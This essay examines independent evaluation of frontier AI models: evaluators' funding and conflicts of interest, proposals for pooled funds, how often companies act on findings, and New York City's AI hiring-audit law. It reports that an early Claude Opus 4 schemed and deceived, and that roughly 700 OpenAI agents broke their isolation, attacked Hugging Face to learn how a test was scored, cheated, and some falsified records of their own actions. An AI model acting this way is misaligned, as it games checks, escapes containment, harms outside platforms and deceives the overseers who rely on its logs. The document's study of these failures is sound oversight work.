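A company can also gain influence by funding a benchmark that is later used to test its models. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems commissioned from mathematicians. The best models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

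OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a set of problems OpenAI wouldn't see. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Epoch admitted that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness.

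Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This result doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI may have given its version more computing time or used a different selection of problems. But outsiders couldn't rule out misuse, because the only safeguard at the time of the announcement was a private promise. Epoch could have avoided much of the suspicion by naming its funder from the start and finishing the hidden set before anyone published a score.

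### People who change sides

Evaluators and developers also hire from each other. If an evaluator earns $200,000 and a developer might offer her $600,000, she has $400,000 a year at stake, whatever the rules about fees.

AEF-1 includes a question about whether any staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the standard's question. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. Scientific journals often ask about past competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant.

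Family ties are harder to define. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves to start an evaluation organisation, and then evaluates her company while she offers him a job. None of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would reveal these conflicts, although the standard has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts.

### The dispute over METR

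These ties became a public controversy in September 2026. METR had recently investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said that developers should embed evaluators such as METR.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives saw existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its donors fund much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left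 to join METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Their suitability is a good reason to hire them, but it doesn't justify leaving their connections out of a report.

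Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to step aside. The essay also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

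The two main accusations against METR imply different errors. Friends at Anthropic, or donors who own part of it, might make METR too reassuring, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe might make it too alarming. METR's reviews don't fit either accusation neatly, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low but rejected much of the company's argument. This is modest evidence of independence but not proof, because a company can easily tolerate criticism that doesn't delay a product.

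*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy has a similar test: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test is good, but someone outside METR should apply it too. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts publicly, which would be cheap compared with $71 million.

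### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

Several proposals would stop developers from choosing who evaluates them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million.

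This would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but they would still depend on the industry. If the fund's assessors became too critical, its members could all cut their contributions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a milder version of this problem. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to add more money to the trust.

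They would therefore make the contributions compulsory by law. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and choose evaluators partly on the quality of their past work. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick the replacement. The administrator would also keep a reserve to fund repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. These repeat evaluations come closest to Gujarat's repeat visits.

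Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures, because that would reward exaggeration. In Gujarat, auditors' bonuses depended on agreement with a second measurement, so they had no reason to exaggerate. A similar bonus could work for AI tests with clear right answers, but on harder questions it might encourage evaluators to guess what the second team would conclude.

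The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would also assign accredited auditors to developers, under federal oversight. Companies would pay fees, but only if they opted in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out and hire a friendlier auditor. Customers or insurers could discourage this by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions expose federal agencies to more partisan influence, and a clearinghouse that answers to the government might not escape it.

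### Other people who could pay

Taxpayers could fund evaluators directly. METR already has a small contract with the European AI Office, and Britain's AISI is among its supporters. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by a company to be lenient so that it will choose them again. Auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to be careful, because that body decides whether to reappoint them. Public funding is less flexible, though, because tendering is slow and a new model may be out before the contract is ready. Governments can also want a particular answer, especially about a model they hope to use. Fees from AI developers could cover the cost instead of taxes, much as American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their medicines.

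Insurers could also pay evaluators. Like AIUC, they lose money when a reassuring report is wrong. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV began similarly. Koivula and Tlaie recount that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. According to The Decoder, Brundage expects insurers to start demanding AI audits even if no law requires them.

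But an insurer cares only about the losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $100 million of damage or $10 billion. It would have little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two accidents, and none to test for harms that the policy excludes. Insurers therefore seem better suited to funding evaluations of ordinary business products than tests of catastrophic risk.

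### Would cooling-off periods help?

A cooling-off period stops people from evaluating a company soon after working there, or from joining it soon after evaluating it. It reduces the reward for leniency by delaying the job offer, but it also shrinks an already small pool of experts. Under a two-year rule, a researcher who left a frontier developer could not evaluate it until their knowledge was several model generations old. Rotating evaluators, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, has the same drawback and may achieve little by itself, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were falsely passing 29% of readings.

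A better start would be a narrower rule that requires evaluators to disclose any work for the developer or its competitors in the past four years, and to leave the evaluation immediately if they begin job talks with the developer. This rule would cover individual evaluators, in addition to the embedding letter's ban on payments to their organisation that depend on the findings.

The six companies that signed the White House accord could adopt most of Gujarat's reforms without waiting for Congress. They could let an outside body choose their auditors, pay the fees in advance through that body, and set aside a fifth of the money for a second team to repeat part of the work. The main weakness would be that a company could still withdraw after a bad report, so the agreement should commit each company for several years and require the outside body to announce any withdrawal.

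## What have outside evaluations changed so far?

Outside evaluators have persuaded AI companies to fix some specific faults, but companies have not publicly described fixes for most of the serious risks evaluators have reported. A developer can ignore what independent evaluators report even after paying them and giving them full access.

### How often companies respond in public

The best count so far is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, which the team narrowed down in steps:

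| Group | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a documented company response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86% of the 179) |

Each of the 211 findings had to rest on empirical evidence and concern an identifiable model or developer. The team used frontier developers' own published safety frameworks to judge whether a finding might be a hazard, so companies can't easily dismiss the findings as risks that only outsiders care about.

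To count as having responded, a company must publicly describe a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The mitigation must also be proportionate to the risk. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, and the company's next release notes mention "improved safety in many languages". That wouldn't count, even if the company had completely fixed the problem, because the notes describe no specific change and don't mention the evaluator.

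The study also documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (about 19%), but only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing response can mean

Judging by these figures alone, companies could have acted on anywhere from 25 to all 179 of the findings, so the study doesn't show that they ignored 154 serious ones.

A company may keep a fix quiet because describing it would help attackers get around it. It may not credit the evaluator because its own staff had already found the fault. It may have withdrawn the model, or disagreed with the finding for good reasons. The developer of an open-weight model can't change copies people have already downloaded, so it may be able to do little except improve the next version. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the newest reports before the study came out.

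Changes in reporting could also distort any trend. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that public reporting on outside audits has worsened over time. If so, documented responses could become rarer even if companies fix as many problems as before.

The public record also leaves out some findings. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes arrangements in which the company reviews and may redact evaluators' work before they can publish it, or summarises the findings itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that exit clauses in some agreements can let a developer keep adverse findings private and reveal only that a review took place. Outsiders don't know whether companies act on these hidden findings more or less often than on published ones.

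A confidential register could show much of what outside evaluations have changed. For each finding, it would record when the company learned of it, how serious it was, what the company changed and whether the evaluator confirmed the fix. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system, in which the company and an oversight body would both receive the full report, so the body could hold the company to any corrective action. The public would get a shorter statement on each evaluation, along with anonymous figures on recurring faults. Officials could then count sensitive fixes without describing them publicly.

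Evaluators could rerun the tests behind the 154 findings on the companies' current models without waiting for a register, at least where the public interface is enough. If 100 of the faults had disappeared, the 86% would look much less alarming. That still wouldn't show that the evaluators' reports caused the fixes, since newer models may be better for other reasons.

An experiment with minor faults could separate the two explanations. Suppose an evaluator finds 40, tells the company about 20 chosen at random, and holds back the other 20 for a month. If 15 of the reported faults are gone by then, but only 4 of the others, reporting probably made the difference. Holding back reports of faults that could cause serious harm would be irresponsible.

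### Findings that led to a change

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. In 2025, for example, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported that it fixed both within one business day.

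In September 2025 Anthropic described similar work by CAISI and Britain's AISI on the safeguards around its Claude models. Anthropic patched several of the weaknesses they found. One attack worked so broadly that the company redesigned part of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

Apollo Research's effect on the release of Claude Opus 4 is harder to determine. Apollo tested an early version in 2025, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic released a later version with further safety training. The company published Apollo's advice but said the findings largely matched what its own staff had observed. Apollo may have changed the release, or only confirmed a decision that Anthropic would have made anyway.

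Most of these faults were easy to act on because the testers could demonstrate them, an engineer could reproduce them, and the company could fix them without giving up the product. A finding like METR's in October 2026, that Anthropic's evidence couldn't confidently rule out misalignment, is much harder to act on because no patch would resolve it. The company would need better evidence, which might take a year to collect and might be unfavorable. Counting fixes will therefore tend to make evaluators who look for security flaws seem more useful than those who question a company's reasoning.

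### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known outside investigation so far followed an accident in an OpenAI test of hacking ability. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, during the test. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details by July 24, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. According to The Decoder, METR then publicly called for companies to investigate the most serious such incidents in depth, ideally with independent researchers. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate.

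METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the investigation's terms in unusual detail. Two people from METR and one from Redwood set out to answer seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior.

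OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They started with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set, which gave them six days and about 1,300 records in total. They also received the messages that agents had sent one another and interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

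To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Few outside reviews of AI companies have checked in this way whether the company left something out.

They still couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to read records too long for three people to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol did this reading, and it also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that the model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents too charitably, and couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

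#### What the investigators found

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators also revised the account of the agents' motive. The Decoder, covering OpenAI's first disclosure, reported that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that their designers had unintentionally made impossible to complete as instructed. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a general way to cheat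 within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small, experimental falsifications in about 7% of the records.

METR's account suggests that developers should remove impossible tasks and protect the records they use to monitor agents, as well as hide the answers better. Better hiding might have been enough if the agents had only tried to get the answers.

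METR's contribution is difficult to separate from OpenAI's. OpenAI published its findings on the same day as METR, August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR hadn't seen that report before publication and didn't check its claims.

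#### What the investigators couldn't examine or publish

The agreement covered June 26 to July 13. It left out earlier, related behavior during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, and they did not study how the behavior arose in training. They could therefore explain much of what had happened but had little basis for recommending changes to OpenAI.

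OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed METR to quote 30 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the public report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

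METR also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Paying evaluators through an independent fund wouldn't remove this pressure, because it comes from the company's power to refuse access.

#### What followed

OpenAI made large changes that August, but it is unclear how much METR influenced them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also kept much of its research on Astra, an unreleased model, paused until the work could meet a tougher security standard.

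OpenAI announced this on August 18, eight days before METR published. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The company had also concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had committed in its safety framework to pausing development at that level.

By then, the investigators had spent all six of their days at OpenAI and given it earlier versions of their report. They may have influenced the decision privately, but no public evidence shows that they did. Under the Belfer Center's definition, the pause wouldn't count as a response to METR's findings, because OpenAI didn't attribute it to them. The definition can therefore miss a major safety decision, but counting every change that followed an evaluation would be worse.

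Some readers thought the terms were too weak. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had taken full credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. If companies won't agree to this, the commenter suggested, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

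This would fix the biggest weakness of the July agreement, which was that OpenAI helped decide which questions the investigators could ask. But a legal investigation might have started later, and staff might have talked less freely, whereas METR found OpenAI's researchers very forthcoming.

### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators' accountability arrangements with those of oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal rules modelled on those sectors could make AI companies respond more consistently. The rules would cover access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Of these, access has received most of the attention in AI.

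The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) audited how the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews companies' disclosures and made three recommendations. Managers had about a month to reply. They agreed to all three and gave dates for the work. The final report includes their reply, so readers can check back on those dates to see what happened. METR's reports on AI companies rarely include anything comparable, though *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also favors public recommendations with responses from the developer.

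When an organization promises to act on an evaluation, someone still needs to check that it does. In August 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) reported problems with how the contractor at a nuclear waste treatment plant in Hanford, Washington, had followed up on earlier independent assessments. Formal follow-up hadn't guaranteed that the contractor fixed everything, but the department checked and reported the failure as a separate finding.

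Regulators can also reject a plan that doesn't address the cause of a problem. At a research reactor run by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, government inspectors found apparent safety violations and criticised NIST's analysis of the causes and its proposed corrections, according to the *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* (2023). That assessment came afterwards and examined the habits and attitudes of the people running the reactor.

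These industries have an easier job in some respects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what result a drug trial should look for or what makes an aircraft safe to fly. AI models also change faster. A developer might reasonably respond to a finding by saying that it plans to replace the model next month. The evaluator should then repeat the test on the replacement, but can do so only if the company agrees or the law requires it.

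### A law that few employers appeared to follow

New York City has tested whether a legal duty can make audits routine. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers who use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates in the city about the tools. The rules took effect in July 2023.

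The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, women's *impact ratio* is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. Other laws still prohibit discrimination.

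*Null Compliance* (2024) was the first large check on compliance. 155 student investigators searched 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

Some employers in that 95% probably used no such tool and so didn't break the law. Others may have used one and decided that the law didn't apply to them. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

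#### How the wording let employers opt out

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, so a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticises how much this leaves to the companies.

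An employer might have 1,000 applicants for one job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications, giving the score the same weight as experience. The employer could argue that it needs no audit because no factor outweighs the others. But the recruiter never reads the other 950 applications, so the ranking has in effect determined their outcome. An official might well reject the employer's argument, but would first have to know how the recruiter worked.

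Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to make such an argument, since a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue. Nearly all the audits the student investigators found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

The city's rule on auditors' independence is fairly strict. It excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, so a consultant could not audit her own work. But the rule achieves little when employers can decide that they don't need an auditor.

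#### What the state found later

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its reviews of employers inaccurate. The department had examined 32 companies and found one possible violation, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 possible violations.

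The gap in detection matters more than the size of the fines. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of violations could in theory cost an employer more than $500,000. But an employer has much less reason to fear these fines if it expects the city to miss 16 out of 17 violations.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little to look for violations on its own. Waiting for complaints works badly because applicants seldom know that software rejected them, especially if the employer has decided it needn't tell them. The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should catch employers who plainly ignore the law, but the city would have to change its definition to reach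 those who have found a way around the law.

A frontier developer can't avoid Illinois's audit law by having an employee read the output, because the law applies to companies above set levels of computing power and revenue.
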